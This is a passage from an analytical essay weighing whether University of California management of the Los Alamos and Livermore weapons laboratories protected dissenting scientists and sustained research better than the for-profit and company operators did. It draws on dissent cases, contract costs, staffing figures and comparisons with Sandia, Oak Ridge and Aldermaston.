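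The university eventually helped him. By July 1988 Woodruff was running Livermore's work on verifying Soviet compliance with arms treaties, and Blum credited Gardner with guiding Woodruff's return to a position of authority. A scientist at a company could not have appealed to a university president, though he might have been able to appeal to a chief executive. Even so, Woodruff had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable, and said he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him. Hardman records that he later moved to Los Alamos, which the university also ran.

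Hardman, drawing on the papers of a faculty group critical of the laboratories, writes that five of the eight scientists involved in GAO's interviews said GAO had misrepresented them. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that Representative Pete Stark asked GAO to retract its report and that GAO refused. In March 1989 a House subcommittee under John Dingell opened its own inquiry. Dingell complained to the Secretary of Energy that the university's lawyers had interviewed potential witnesses before his staff could reach them. A company under investigation might well have done the same, which is some evidence against the claim that a university protects dissenters better than a company would.

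### The test-ban lobbying charge

A second dispute was over whether laboratory staff, working under a university's name, had lobbied Congress against a complete test ban. GAO's *Nuclear Test Lobbying* (1987) found that DOE had briefed members of Congress extensively to influence their views on testing, but had not broken any applicable statute. Brown thought GAO had vindicated the laboratories, but noted that it had criticised DOE for using laboratory staff in some management roles.

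Brown replied that the government kept asking the laboratories what a ban would do to the stockpile. "Often, when we respond, we read in the news that we have been lobbying," he wrote. This reasonably answers the charge of impropriety, since Congress could hardly debate a ban without asking the people who designed the warheads. But the critics also complained that Congress was hearing only one side.

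Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, strongly favoured a test ban. He thought there was some justification for the view that laboratory scientists had gone "beyond the bounds of propriety", though he admitted that he had sometimes felt obliged to argue for tests when he held office. He also believed that only a manager like the University of California would let the ban's supporters inside the laboratories speak out. His opinion carries more weight because he disagreed with the laboratories on testing, but he worked at the university's Berkeley laboratory and gave no example of another operator silencing anyone.

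DOE was less willing to hear from those supporters. In 1987 S. R. Foley, the assistant secretary for defence programmes, said it was "inappropriate" for a member of Livermore's staff to review Batzel's testimony. But that same year six members of Congress asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons physicist, study whether the stockpile would stay reliable without testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab* reported that Kidder had often disagreed with the laboratory's official positions. Batzel agreed to the request, and Kidder got the time and information he needed. The weapons programme wrote its own study and reached different conclusions.

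Kidder's study is the clearest known case of a scientist at either laboratory contesting its official position with the director's consent. Brown believed it was the first time anyone had asked an internal critic to do such a study, and doubted that it could have happened elsewhere in the defence community. But the request came from Congress, and nobody in the university's administration seems to have proposed anything similar. Woodruff had wanted to correct the record on his own initiative but was unable to.

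In July 1988, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned against public disagreement, telling reporters at Livermore that "all this needs to be fought out inside the lab". He said Woodruff's criticism had damaged the laboratory and that opponents of missile defence were exploiting it. He then publicly took a side, saying "I put my money on Dr. Teller", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff replied that laboratory scientists had a responsibility to give technical assessments in their fields, regardless of who used them. The University of California Academic Senate recorded in 1989 that critics had also faulted the university for responding slowly to Herrington.

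The state legislature had by then asked the university to make sure that the laboratories allowed dissent. The resolution's author, Tom Hayden, wanted new overseers who had never worked for the laboratories. Frazer said the overseers were "overwhelmingly likely" to be current or former laboratory employees, because they would have to understand the projects, the Los Angeles Times reported. He had a point about expertise, but a scientist with a complaint about laboratory managers would then have taken it to someone who had probably worked with those managers.

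### Hugh DeWitt's clearance

Hugh DeWitt's case suggests that the university's record did not improve much under the 1992 contracts. DeWitt, the Livermore physicist who had criticised the weapons programme in print, lost his security clearance after officials accused him of basing a review article on classified material. According to the University of California Academic Senate's 1996 report, all of the material had already appeared in the Congressional Record.

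Warren Gold's committee, which wrote the report, gave DeWitt's case only one sentence and did not include the officials' side. It cited his treatment as evidence that the university's protection of critics still left "much to be desired". The committee had earlier called the university's previous record, including the Woodruff case, "disappointing".

DeWitt's long career also supports the view that the university tolerated dissent. He had worked at Livermore for at least 35 years before he lost his clearance, and for some of that time he publicly attacked its main programme. Many employers would have dismissed him. But the university could not guarantee his clearance, and a weapons scientist without one cannot read the documents needed to check the laboratory's claims. An operator can therefore keep a critic on staff without being able to preserve the access he needs.

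### James Doyle's dismissal

Classification was also central to the case of James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation at Los Alamos for 17 years. By then the for-profit partnership LANS was running the laboratory. In his spare time Doyle wrote an article arguing that nuclear deterrence was a "myth" and that abolishing nuclear weapons, a goal President Obama had endorsed, would make the United States safer. The London journal Survival published it in February 2013.

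The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported that Doyle had shown a draft to a senior manager, who told him to balance it with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons. Doyle also submitted the article for a security check, although laboratory rules did not require one for private work. The classification office authorised the article for unlimited public release, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

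Within a week of publication, a member of the weapons directorate and a House Armed Services Committee staff member had asked whether Doyle's article contained secrets. Three trained reviewers said it did not, but the laboratory's chief classification officer overruled them. Officials told Doyle he would lose a day's pay for every day he refused to hand over his home computer, and then searched it and deleted drafts. The laboratory suspended his main clearance for a month and later withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. His lawyer said Doyle had no right to appeal because the laboratory had "withdrawn" this access and not "revoked" it.

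Doyle used every procedure open to him. An internal review found that he had followed the rules, but that those who thought the article classified had acted in good faith. It therefore found "no evidence of infringement of intellectual freedom". DOE's classification director upheld the ruling that the article was classified. NNSA dismissed his whistleblower complaint, and in June 2014 DOE's appeals office agreed, reasoning that a debatable classification decision was not a substantial violation of any rule. On 8 July, a day after the Center for Public Integrity asked NNSA about the case, Los Alamos dismissed him, telling him that he was part of a programme of layoffs.

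In the laboratory's defence, classification reviewers at the State Department also thought the article contained secrets, and Doyle's former supervisor said that money for his kind of expertise had become hard to find. DOE argued that readers assume a writer identified as a laboratory employee is drawing on secret knowledge. This is also the best argument for how officials treated DeWitt, since a cleared scientist who repeats a published secret may seem to confirm it.

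But managers had objected to Doyle's opinions before anyone raised classification. By his account, after an earlier article in 2010, a division leader told him that reviewers would check his future writing for "message and political content". He had asked the laboratory whether the later article was safe to publish, and it had said yes, but this did not protect him. The physicist Richard Garwin and other experts signed a letter to the Secretary of Energy about the case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* reports that NNSA's administrator later told the organization that DOE would review its classification standards for ambiguities.

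The Center for Public Integrity's long account of Doyle's case mentions no action by the University of California. Woodruff had been able to take his grievance to the university's president, but Doyle complained to ethics officers at the laboratory and at DOE. The companies that joined the university in LANS are not clearly to blame for the change. DeWitt lost his clearance while the university was still the only operator, and Doyle, a political scientist who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, would have been more exposed than a senior weapons designer like Woodruff under any management.

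### Dissent that left no record

These cases show that having a university as operator did not reliably protect critics, but not how often it did. Journalists and committees learned of Woodruff, DeWitt and Doyle because something had gone wrong. If a manager listened to an objection and changed a briefing, or ignored an awkward article, nobody had a reason to file a grievance. Defenders of the university, on the other hand, may have remembered Kidder because his treatment reflected well on the laboratory.

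Scientists who kept quiet are even harder to count. Fulco said that he and his colleagues knew of only a handful of strong dissenters among more than 2,000 technical and scientific staff. One explanation is that people who object to nuclear weapons seldom apply to design them, and another is that dissenters were afraid to speak. "You cross Teller at your peril here," a scientist with more than 30 years at Livermore told the Los Angeles Times anonymously. Woodruff had been one of the most senior people in the laboratory, so his move to an analyst's job could have made junior colleagues afraid to dissent.

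Fulco was surprised that laboratory scientists hardly ever criticised the missile defence programme publicly, when so many physicists outside the laboratories opposed it. Brown, who worked among them, reported "a wide spectrum of views" at Livermore about whether missile defence could work, and said one colleague regarded the prospect of an extremely effective defence with "healthy skepticism". If both men were right, Livermore's scientists were already keeping most of their disagreement inside the laboratory, as Herrington wanted.

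## What changed when companies joined the university as operators

The University of California began sharing control of Los Alamos with private companies in June 2006, and of Livermore in October 2007. The laboratories then cost much more to run, and many of their staff resented the change. The evidence that their science suffered is weaker, and much of the trouble people blamed on the companies had started earlier. Because the university remained a partner, the change is evidence of what companies and a profit motive added, but not of how the laboratories would have done without a university.

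### The same scientists under a new employer

About 18,000 employees moved from the university to LANS or LLNS, the partnerships that had won the contracts. *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007) explained the new arrangement to the university's faculty. Only six members of each partnership's board could vote. The university appointed three, including the chair, who could break most ties. Bechtel appointed the other three, one of whom represented the smaller companies. The university nominated the laboratory director and senior science managers, while the companies nominated the deputy director and most business and operations managers.

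The university was therefore at least Bechtel's equal on paper. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a press release about an article critical of the new operators, called the university a "junior partner", but the partnership agreements do not support that description. The university bears some of the responsibility for what followed.

The first directors under the new operators had also run laboratories for the university. Michael Anastasio, who had run Livermore since 2002, moved to Los Alamos to run it for LANS. George Miller became Livermore's director in 2006 and stayed through the handover. The sites, the equipment and the main job stayed the same.

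The terms of employment and payment changed more. The best source on them is the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), which a committee wrote at Congress's request and first released in February 2012.

| | The university alone | LANS and LLNS |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The university | The partnerships |
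| Yearly fee | Under $10 million per laboratory | About $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore |
| New Mexico tax | Exempt | Payable at Los Alamos |
| Retirement benefits | The university's pension plan | The partnerships' own plans |
| Length of contract | Usually five years | Seven years, which NNSA could extend to 20 for good performance |

About 30 percent of each fee was fixed, and the rest depended on NNSA's yearly evaluation. The National Research Council found that only 6 to 10 percent of the variable part depended directly on the quality of science and engineering, although Eklund and Oakley told the faculty that research quality was the main criterion in the evaluation. At Los Alamos the variable part came to about $54 million in 2010, so the partners could earn only about $3 million to $5 million directly from the quality of the science and engineering.

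Most of the money rewarded safe, secure and orderly operations. Four years after the handover, Lucibella and Levine's *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore* quoted Terry Wallace, who was in charge of science at Los Alamos. He said that the yearly contract encouraged compliance with federal rules and added, "There are no DOE regulations about science".

### What the change cost

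Los Alamos had to pay for the new arrangement out of its own budget. Lucibella and Levine reported that LANS received a $72 million fee in 2009, whereas the most the university had ever received for running the laboratory was $7.65 million, in 1998. (The figures of $25 million to $30 million a year from the 1990s appear to be totals for all the university's laboratories.) LANS also had to pay New Mexico's gross receipts tax, a tax on business sales. The university had been exempt as a public body.

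The extra cost in a year was roughly:

- **Fee:** $72 million − $7.65 million = about $64 million
- **State tax:** $74 million to $91 million
- **Total:** about $140 million to $155 million

The extra cost equals 6 to 7 percent of Los Alamos's 2012 budget of $2.2 billion, or 5 to 6 percent of its 2011 budget of $2.55 billion.

More than half of this money went to New Mexico in tax. The laboratory lost that money, but for the country as a whole it was a transfer from federal taxpayers to a state government, which could spend it on schools or roads. Excluding the tax, the extra fee was about 3 percent of the budget. Some of the fee went to the university, which said it spent its share on research and similar purposes.

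Other estimates include the cost of new benefits. The National Research Council estimated that annual costs at Los Alamos had risen by around $140 million, made up of $40 million to $50 million in fees, $65 million in tax and $30 million in contributions to a new retirement plan. *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth* (Gusterson, 2012) reports that Anastasio put the taxes and benefits alone at $225 million, and adds the fee to reach a total of $275 million. The council's committee thought annual costs at Livermore had risen by about $70 million, while Miller, the laboratory's director, told it the increase was $130 million.

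The committee warned that a fair comparison was difficult. The government saved large sums on its payments to the university's pension system but did not pass the savings on to the laboratories, so the change cost the laboratories more than it cost the government. Scientists were right that they had less money for research, and this was part of the reason.

### Who left

Before the handover, people feared that scientists would leave Los Alamos in large numbers. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) reported that about 95 percent of employees had responded to job offers from LANS by the middle of May. Some of those responses may have been refusals, so the figure does not show how many people stayed. But the National Research Council later found no increase in the turnover of scientists and engineers, apart from Livermore's job cuts. A senior Los Alamos scientist told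 the committee that about 4 percent of staff left each year, and a Livermore manager estimated that turnover there had peaked at about 5 percent. Both figures are individual estimates, and the committee did not publish departures by year.

The largest losses were at Livermore, whose workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000 between 2006 and 2008. According to Lucibella and Levine, the laboratory laid off about 440 people, including about 150 scientists and engineers, and almost 1,500 more accepted payments to leave. Most of the scientists it laid off had worked there for at least 20 years. A spokeswoman blamed the new contract's costs, a lower budget, inflation and rising medical bills.

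A rough calculation suggests that the contract was not the main cause of the job losses. Suppose each employee cost Livermore $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads. The committee's estimate of $70 million in extra costs would then have paid for 350 people, and Miller's $130 million would have paid for 650. The laboratory lost about 2,000. On these assumptions, the change of operator accounts for between a sixth and a third of the loss. The layoffs damaged morale out of proportion to their number, because they hit staff who had expected to spend their whole careers at the laboratory.

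Los Alamos started with a shortfall of about $175 million, which APS News attributed to taxes, fees, salary increases and retirement benefits while Congress was expected to hold the budget flat. Anastasio promised not to cut regular staff, and the laboratory avoided significant layoffs for several years. In February 2012 it announced that its budget had fallen by $350 million in a year, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos looks to cut its workforce* (2012). It then lost 557 of its 7,600 permanent employees to voluntary redundancy, according to Physics Today's *LANL sheds 557 employees* (2012). The budget cut, made by the federal government, was more than twice the yearly cost of the new fee and tax combined.

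Recruitment did not collapse either. Los Alamos had more postdoctoral researchers than ever in 2011, and it recruited permanent staff from among them. But a Livermore manager who hired computing specialists told the National Research Council that 80 percent of candidates accepted his offers, down from 98 percent. Some people blamed competition from companies like Google, which any operator would have faced.

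### Morale and published research

Morale at Los Alamos was already poor when LANS took over. Brad Holian, a physicist there, called it extremely low in APS News (2006), months before the change. He and a recently retired colleague were critical of the existing management. A few months after the change, another physicist told APS News that the research environment was about the same, and that the only difference he could see was "more managers".

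By about 2010 the complaints were more specific. Staff told Lucibella and Levine that profit and avoiding risk had replaced science as the priority, and that the contract encouraged people to under-report accidents. Many would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation from their employers. (Four years later, Los Alamos dismissed James Doyle, who had written against nuclear deterrence.) Wallace agreed that morale was a problem. He said that staff who thought of the laboratory as theirs had found themselves working for corporate managers who seemed to have been "dropped from outer space".

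The National Research Council's committee heard similar complaints, but most people who spoke about morale described the handover itself or the layoffs at Livermore. The committee found staff still highly motivated. Reporters can find unhappy employees if they look for them, and staff may be on their best behaviour when a committee visits, so neither account reliably shows how many people were unhappy. A yearly staff survey would have helped, but no results from one seem to be public.

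The number of research papers is easier to compare. These are the laboratories' own counts, as the National Research Council published them:

| Year | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | – | 1,296 |
| 2006 | – | 1,237 |
| 2007 | 1,928 | 1,162 |
| 2008 | 1,780 | 1,097 |
| 2009 | 1,743 | 1,001 |
| 2010 | – | 910 |
| 2011 | 2,079 | – |

The number of papers from Los Alamos dipped and then recovered to its highest level since 2006. At Livermore it fell by 26 percent between 2006 and 2010, but the workforce shrank by 22 percent over roughly the same period, so the number of papers per thousand employees fell only from about 137 to 130. Most of Livermore's decline therefore seems to reflect the loss of staff rather than lower productivity among those who remained. The decline had also begun before LLNS took over.

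Gusterson cited newspaper figures showing a steeper fall, from 1,400 papers in 2005 to 800 in 2010. If those figures are right, output per employee fell by about a quarter, and his case is much stronger. The laboratory's own series is probably more reliable because it gives a figure for every year.

### Accidents and the lost extension

NNSA brought in companies mainly to improve safety, security and business management. Tyler Przybylek, a former NNSA official, wrote most of the LANS contract. He told Physics Today (*What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?*, 2016) that he had expected industrial managers, who cared about their fee and reputation, to insist on doing things properly when university scientists wanted to do them as they always had. He also expected Bechtel to bring better systems for finance, procurement and personnel. He said that, "for whatever reason", the model never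 worked as planned.

The early results were mixed. Recordable injuries and illnesses at Los Alamos fell from 217 in 2004 to 105 in 2008, according to ORISE, a DOE institute that tracked workers' health. But the numbers had been falling before LANS arrived, and most of the other sites in the programme also improved. Security under LANS started badly when, within months of the handover, police on a drug raid found classified documents that a subcontractor's archivist had apparently taken home.

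Larger failures followed. LANS could not carry out major plutonium operations in its main plutonium building. After the waste barrel burst in 2014, NNSA and LANS agreed to pay $74 million to settle New Mexico's claims. In May 2015 an accident at an electrical substation injured nine workers, one of them critically.

NNSA used the fee to punish LANS, as the contract's designers had intended. *Nuclear Contractor’s Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*, from the contractor watchdog POGO, welcomed a cut much larger than the one POGO had asked for. Physics Today's figures imply a smaller penalty, with LANS receiving 45 percent of its maximum performance payment for the 2014 fiscal year, plus the fixed fee. By either account, LANS lost more than $20 million, but its performance still did not improve enough.

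To earn each extra year on the contract, LANS had to score at least 51 out of 100 in all six categories of its evaluation. For 2015 it scored 49 in operations and infrastructure, though its ratings in the other five categories ranged from good to excellent. It had also fallen short in the two previous years, and NNSA had revoked an earlier extension because of the burst barrel. Under the contract's rules, LANS could earn no more extensions. It lost Los Alamos because of weaknesses in safety, management systems and cybersecurity, the areas the companies had come to fix.

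Two former officials thought the companies had never really committed to the laboratory. Robert Kuckuck, the last director under the university alone, said industry "did not send its A team" and that none of its managers saw their future at Los Alamos. Another former official said Bechtel rotated its people in and out, and that the scientists soon realised they could wait for them to leave. Kuckuck was not neutral, because he wanted a university-led non-profit to take over again, but the other official praised the model companies used at other NNSA sites.

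Livermore is the best evidence against blaming the for-profit contract alone. It had almost the same contract and the same main partners, but no comparable series of accidents. The anonymous official thought the difference was cultural. He said that Los Alamos valued basic physics above everything, while Livermore had always been organised around projects with a definite product. Los Alamos also had more dangerous plutonium operations and an old waste problem to clear up. Przybylek wondered whether it had become too large and complicated for anyone to run well.

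### Were the new operators to blame?

Gusterson (2011) made the best-known case that the government had damaged the laboratories by trying to reform them. His article, *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory*, described a decline in three stages, the last of which was the arrival of LANS. He wrote that Los Alamos scientists considered morale the worst in the laboratory's history. He criticised the new operators for caring more about bonuses than about science. According to the press release about his article, managers also discouraged staff from raising concerns that might affect those bonuses.

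But the first two stages happened while the university was the only operator. After the Wen Ho Lee affair, Gusterson found one of the country's most senior warhead designers going through his files and stamping "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report, in case the last page fell off. Pete Nanos, an admiral, then became director in 2003. When computer disks seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye, Nanos called his staff "cowboys and buttheads" and suspended work for up to seven months. The disks had never existed, and the shutdown cost $370 million, more than two years' worth of the extra fee and tax under LANS.

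Gusterson's history is therefore better evidence against heavy-handed reform than in favour of university management. The university did not prevent the shutdown, which its own director ordered. Siegfried Hecker, who led Los Alamos until 1997, told Lucibella and Levine that the system of governance was already broken when he left and had become worse since. He blamed a combination of security demands, the extra bureaucracy of NNSA and the for-profit contract.

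Congress commissioned the National Research Council's study partly because some members feared that higher fees and taxes had taken money from research and harmed morale, as a congressman explained in the House Armed Services Committee's *Governance, Oversight, and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2012). The study committee visited both laboratories and Sandia, and held open meetings without managers. It repeatedly asked for examples of the fee distorting decisions about science, but nobody gave any.

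The committee also compared the three laboratories and found that Sandia's staff had many of the same complaints, even though its operator had not changed since 1993 and the operator's fee had stayed at about $25 million a year. The committee blamed most of the bureaucracy on the laboratories' "broken" relationship with NNSA rather than on LANS and LLNS. It said NNSA no longer trusted the laboratories and supervised them in too much detail. One Los Alamos scientist wrote that he needed five signatures to attend a physics meeting.

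Gusterson replied that the committee had applied a double standard by accepting staff testimony about the harm done by NNSA but dismissing similar testimony about Bechtel as anecdotal. He argued that if steady turnover showed that Bechtel had not driven people away, it also showed that NNSA had not. He added that unhappy scientists might have stayed only because a severe recession had left them with nowhere else to work. Consistent with this, the director of Los Alamos said in 2012 that fewer people had been leaving voluntarily in recent years, when the job market was poor.

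Gusterson was right that turnover could not settle the question, but he had less reason to wonder whether the report had been "cooked" in Bechtel's favour. Charles Shank, who co-chaired the committee, had previously run the university's laboratory at Berkeley, so any bias might just as easily have favoured the university. Gusterson's reply also did not address the committee's best argument, the comparison with Sandia. That comparison shows that much of the frustration had another cause, but the new contracts could still have made the frustration worse. A Livermore employee of more than 30 years told the committee that efficiency had fallen by at least half over two decades, and that the decline had sped up after LLNS took over.

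The fee may also have helped cause the closer oversight. Przybylek said that once NNSA was paying so much, its officials felt they had to justify the expense and began to micromanage. If he was right, NNSA and the for-profit contract share the blame. But the fee explains only part of the problem. The task force that criticised the GOCO system in 1995 had already found some 30,000 requirements in DOE's orders to certain laboratories, according to the National Research Council. Sandia also suffered from closer oversight without a comparable increase in its fee.

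A second National Research Council committee, made up of technical specialists, examined the quality of the work itself. In September 2013 it called the science and engineering behind the main nuclear missions "healthy and vibrant", according to *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013). It found nothing that would prevent the laboratories from certifying that the warheads worked, but warned that cumbersome safety procedures were making experiments slower and more expensive, and that small facilities were hard to maintain. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Management and of the Science and Engineering*, a presentation on both studies, identified computer scientists as the group least likely to join and most likely to leave in mid-career, because industry offered them interesting and well-paid work.

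This is good evidence that six or seven years of shared control had not ruined the laboratories. It is weaker evidence that the change did no harm, because the committee had no equivalent assessment from before 2006 for comparison. Also, most of the senior scientists had trained under the university, and a laboratory can rely on such people for a long time. The costs are the best-documented effect of the change. The damage to morale was probably real, but nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway.

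### Back to a non-profit operator

The job had changed by the time Triad took over from LANS in November 2018, so the change of operator is not a clean second test of the for-profit model. After the waste accident, DOE decided to take the cleanup of Cold War waste out of the main contract, and another company took it over in April 2018, Exchange Monitor reported. Triad was therefore never responsible for some of the work that had done most to ruin LANS.

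Staff left in unusually large numbers around this handover too. *LANL Regular Employee Population and Demographics, FY15-21* (Daly, Moore and colleagues, 2022) shows a large spike in departures from Los Alamos in the 2018 fiscal year. The transfer of the cleanup work accounted for 123 of them, and some other staff retired early because of the change of operator. That fiscal year ended in September, a month before Triad took charge, so these people cannot have been reacting to how Triad managed them. Many were probably worried about what a new contract would do to their benefits. The for-profit model cannot explain this response, because the laboratory was moving to a non-profit operator. Changing the operator seems to lead some staff to leave, even when the new one is a non-profit.

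Departures fell again over the next three years. Daly and colleagues attributed this partly to the early retirements, which had used up some of the departures that would otherwise have come later, and partly to the pandemic. Meanwhile the laboratory grew. Its total workforce, including students and contractors, was:

| Year | Operator | Total workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | LANS | 11,782 |
| 2012 | LANS | 11,127 |
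| 2016 | LANS | About 10,500 |
| 2018 | LANS, before the handover | About 12,000 |
| 2021 | Triad | 13,494 |

The 2010 figure comes from the Los Alamos Study Group's *Los Alamos Lab Trims Workforce* (2012), and the 2016 figure from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Facts, Figures for 2016* (2018). The sources may have counted some categories of worker differently, but the workforce clearly shrank after the 2012 budget cut and was growing again before Triad arrived. Daly and colleagues found that the number of regular employees had risen in line with the budget, and that the groups needed to make plutonium pits had grown fastest. Triad had to recruit these people, but the jobs existed mainly because Congress decided to spend more on weapons.

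Later figures do not isolate the operator's effect either. GAO's *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024) found that turnover among NNSA's contractors was similar to turnover in the federal government and spiked in 2021 and 2022, when people across the country were changing jobs. Edwards's *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans* (2026) reports that in July 2026 GAO was still urging NNSA to analyse its workforce needs fully.

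NNSA seems to have been more satisfied with Triad than with LANS, since it exercised all five of Triad's option years at once. But NNSA also had good reason to avoid another handover while expanding pit production, so the extension may reflect its need for stability as much as Triad's performance. The university's better-than-expected income from the weapons laboratories is weaker evidence, because it combines income from Triad with income from LLNS, which is still a for-profit partnership.

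The dispute over federal oversight outlasted LANS. In August 2026 DOE updated its laboratories' operating rules to streamline oversight, according to *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026). The National Research Council had asked for less intrusive supervision in 2012, and the government's own task force had done so in 1995, when the university still ran both weapons laboratories alone.

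## How laboratories with other operators compare

Companies have run Sandia since 1949, and they ran Oak Ridge, a research laboratory in Tennessee, from 1945 to 2000. There is little sign that either had weaker scientists than the University of California's laboratories. Oak Ridge also had closer ties with its nearest university than Los Alamos or Livermore had with the university that ran them. This is evidence against the idea that a national laboratory needs a university to run it, but it is inconclusive because the government tended to give companies the laboratories whose work seemed to suit companies.

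### The laboratory the university gave up

Sandia is the closest comparison because its engineers work on the same warheads as Los Alamos and Livermore. It also began as part of Los Alamos, which in 1945 set up a small unit called Z Division outside Albuquerque to assemble bombs. The University of California was therefore Sandia's first operator. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history that Sandia published, reports that the university had never liked this informal extension of its contract. When Z Division became a separate branch in April 1948, the university asked the government to release it from running the branch. The Regents argued that an academic institution should not be associated with ordnance work in peacetime. This argument was odd because the university had agreed three months earlier to keep running Los Alamos, which designed the bombs.

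The technical board at Los Alamos wanted the split for a more practical reason. It thought Sandia needed engineering and commercial management that the university could not supply. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, also wanted factory management, because he had assumed there was a large stockpile of finished bombs and was shocked to learn there was not. The commission chose the telephone company AT&T, which owned both a research organisation, Bell Telephone Laboratories, and a manufacturer, Western Electric. In May 1949 President Truman wrote to AT&T that it had an opportunity to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest". That November about 1,700 University of California employees moved to the payroll of a new Western Electric subsidiary.

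AT&T ran Sandia for no profit and no fee. Its president, Leroy Wilson, insisted on these terms because he feared the kind of publicity DuPont had suffered as a "merchant of death". A company could evidently claim to perform a public service, as the University of California did. AT&T's terms were stricter than the university's, which included a yearly allowance.

AT&T did have other interests at stake. In January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, and Wilson wanted assurances that the Sandia contract would not count against AT&T in court. The department refused to postpone the case formally, but the case made no real progress until 1951. It ended in 1956 with a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric. Furman thinks AT&T had little to gain from Sandia except the government's goodwill, but also notes that the Department of Defense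 became AT&T's ally in later antitrust battles. That goodwill could have been worth more than a fee to a company the government was trying to break up. The University of California's bargain over the Bevatron accelerator was similar.

The best evidence on the quality of Sandia's science comes from a National Research Council committee that reviewed all three weapons laboratories in 2012 and 2013. *The Science Base* (2013), a chapter of the committee's report, rated the research underlying the weapons work "excellent at all three laboratories". It credited Sandia with pioneering a way to compress materials to very high pressures without a sudden shock. Sandia did this with its Z machine, which produces enormous pulses of electric current, and researchers later did similar experiments with Livermore's giant laser. The committee also found that all three laboratories could hire good postdoctoral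 researchers and work with leading academics.

Working conditions at Sandia were in some respects better. Its materials scientists were pleased with their facilities, while some of Livermore's chemistry laboratories were widely considered poor, and researchers at Los Alamos sometimes had to bring their own basic supplies to work. But Sandia's staff complained that safety bureaucracy was slowing experiments on the Z machine.

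This is decent evidence that a company can run a weapons laboratory without driving good scientists away. But "excellent" is a broad grade that could hide real differences between the laboratories. By then Los Alamos and Livermore also had companies among their operators, so the committee was not comparing Sandia with a laboratory that a university ran alone. The quality of Sandia's research also does not show that its staff could safely contradict the government. The best comparative evidence on that question is still Charles Townes's letter about the MX missile, which favoured the university.

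### Oak Ridge and the Black Christmas

Scientists at Oak Ridge once had reason to expect that a university would run their laboratory, but a company got the job instead. The laboratory began as Clinton Laboratories, a wartime centre for plutonium research under the University of Chicago. The chemical company Monsanto took over in 1945. The following year it persuaded Eugene Wigner, a Princeton physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, to take a year's leave and direct the research. He agreed because Monsanto promised that someone else would do the administration.

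Wigner went back to Princeton in 1947, blaming the bureaucracy. ORNL Review's *High-Flux Years* (1992), part of the laboratory's own history, attributes most of his troubles to the Army. The Army's representative, Colonel Walter Leber, had 54 people inspecting construction, security and research, and they even checked the titles of books the library ordered. Monsanto's director at the laboratory objected that Leber was interfering in matters the contract reserved for the company. Monsanto tried to keep officials at a distance, as the University of California's defenders later said the university did, but apparently without much success.

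Monsanto gave up the contract after the Atomic Energy Commission resisted its request for a higher fee and refused to let it build a new reactor nearer its offices. In September 1947 the commission announced that it would negotiate with the University of Chicago. The talks stalled over whether the university or the commission would control salaries, personnel policies and auditing. The university also brought several prominent scientists to see the laboratory, but none would agree to direct it.

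On Christmas Eve the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, gave management of the laboratory to Union Carbide, a chemical company that already ran two uranium plants nearby. Staff heard the news during the holiday parties and remembered it as "Black Christmas". Lilienthal wrote that basic researchers felt they had been "double-crossed". Some thought the government was turning their laboratory into a factory for radioisotopes and chemical processing.

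Their reaction suggests that many scientists preferred a university, but the choice of operator was not its only cause. On the same day, Wilson had decided to move all reactor development to Argonne, near Chicago, including the advanced reactor that Wigner's team had been designing. Staff would have had good reason to be angry about losing that work even if the University of Chicago had taken over.

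Their fears about basic research were exaggerated. The commission kept its promise to support physics, chemistry, biology and metallurgy at Oak Ridge. Union Carbide had as much trouble as the university in finding a well-known director. Alvin Weinberg, a young physicist who had worked with Wigner, turned the job down in 1948 but agreed to lead the research, and he became director in 1955. By 1953 the laboratory had more than 3,600 staff, partly because it had absorbed the research divisions of a neighbouring plant. ORNL Review, a laboratory magazine published while another company held the contract, concludes that Union Carbide "soon proved its mettle". The magazine is not a neutral source, but Weinberg's decision to stay when he could have left for a university gives its conclusion some support.

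### Britain's state laboratory

Government bodies, rather than a university or a company, ran Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory for its first four decades. The physicist William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, led the weapons programme. The laboratory opened at Aldermaston in 1950 as part of a government ministry. In 1954 the government moved it to the new Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, partly because civil service rules made pay and recruitment too rigid. The Ministry of Defence took over the laboratory in 1973, brought in companies to manage it in 1993, and returned it to direct government ownership in 2021.

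Aldermaston's scientists successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, five years after the United States. The next year, the American government agreed to exchange weapons designs with Britain. A state laboratory could evidently find enough capable people for this work. The 1954 reform suggests that freedom from civil service rules helped with recruitment.

Britain is a poor test of the operator's effect for other reasons too. Penney and several of his colleagues had learned about bomb design at a laboratory the University of California ran, and British designers had American help again after 1958. The companies took over just as nuclear testing was ending, so either change could explain any difference in the quality of the work after 1993.

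### The fence and the operator

The most useful comparison of openness comes from Warren Gold's faculty committee. In the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996), the committee asked how much of the two weapons laboratories' collaboration was actually with the university that ran them. The university had no reliable figures of its own, so the committee used the laboratories' counts for the 1995 fiscal year:

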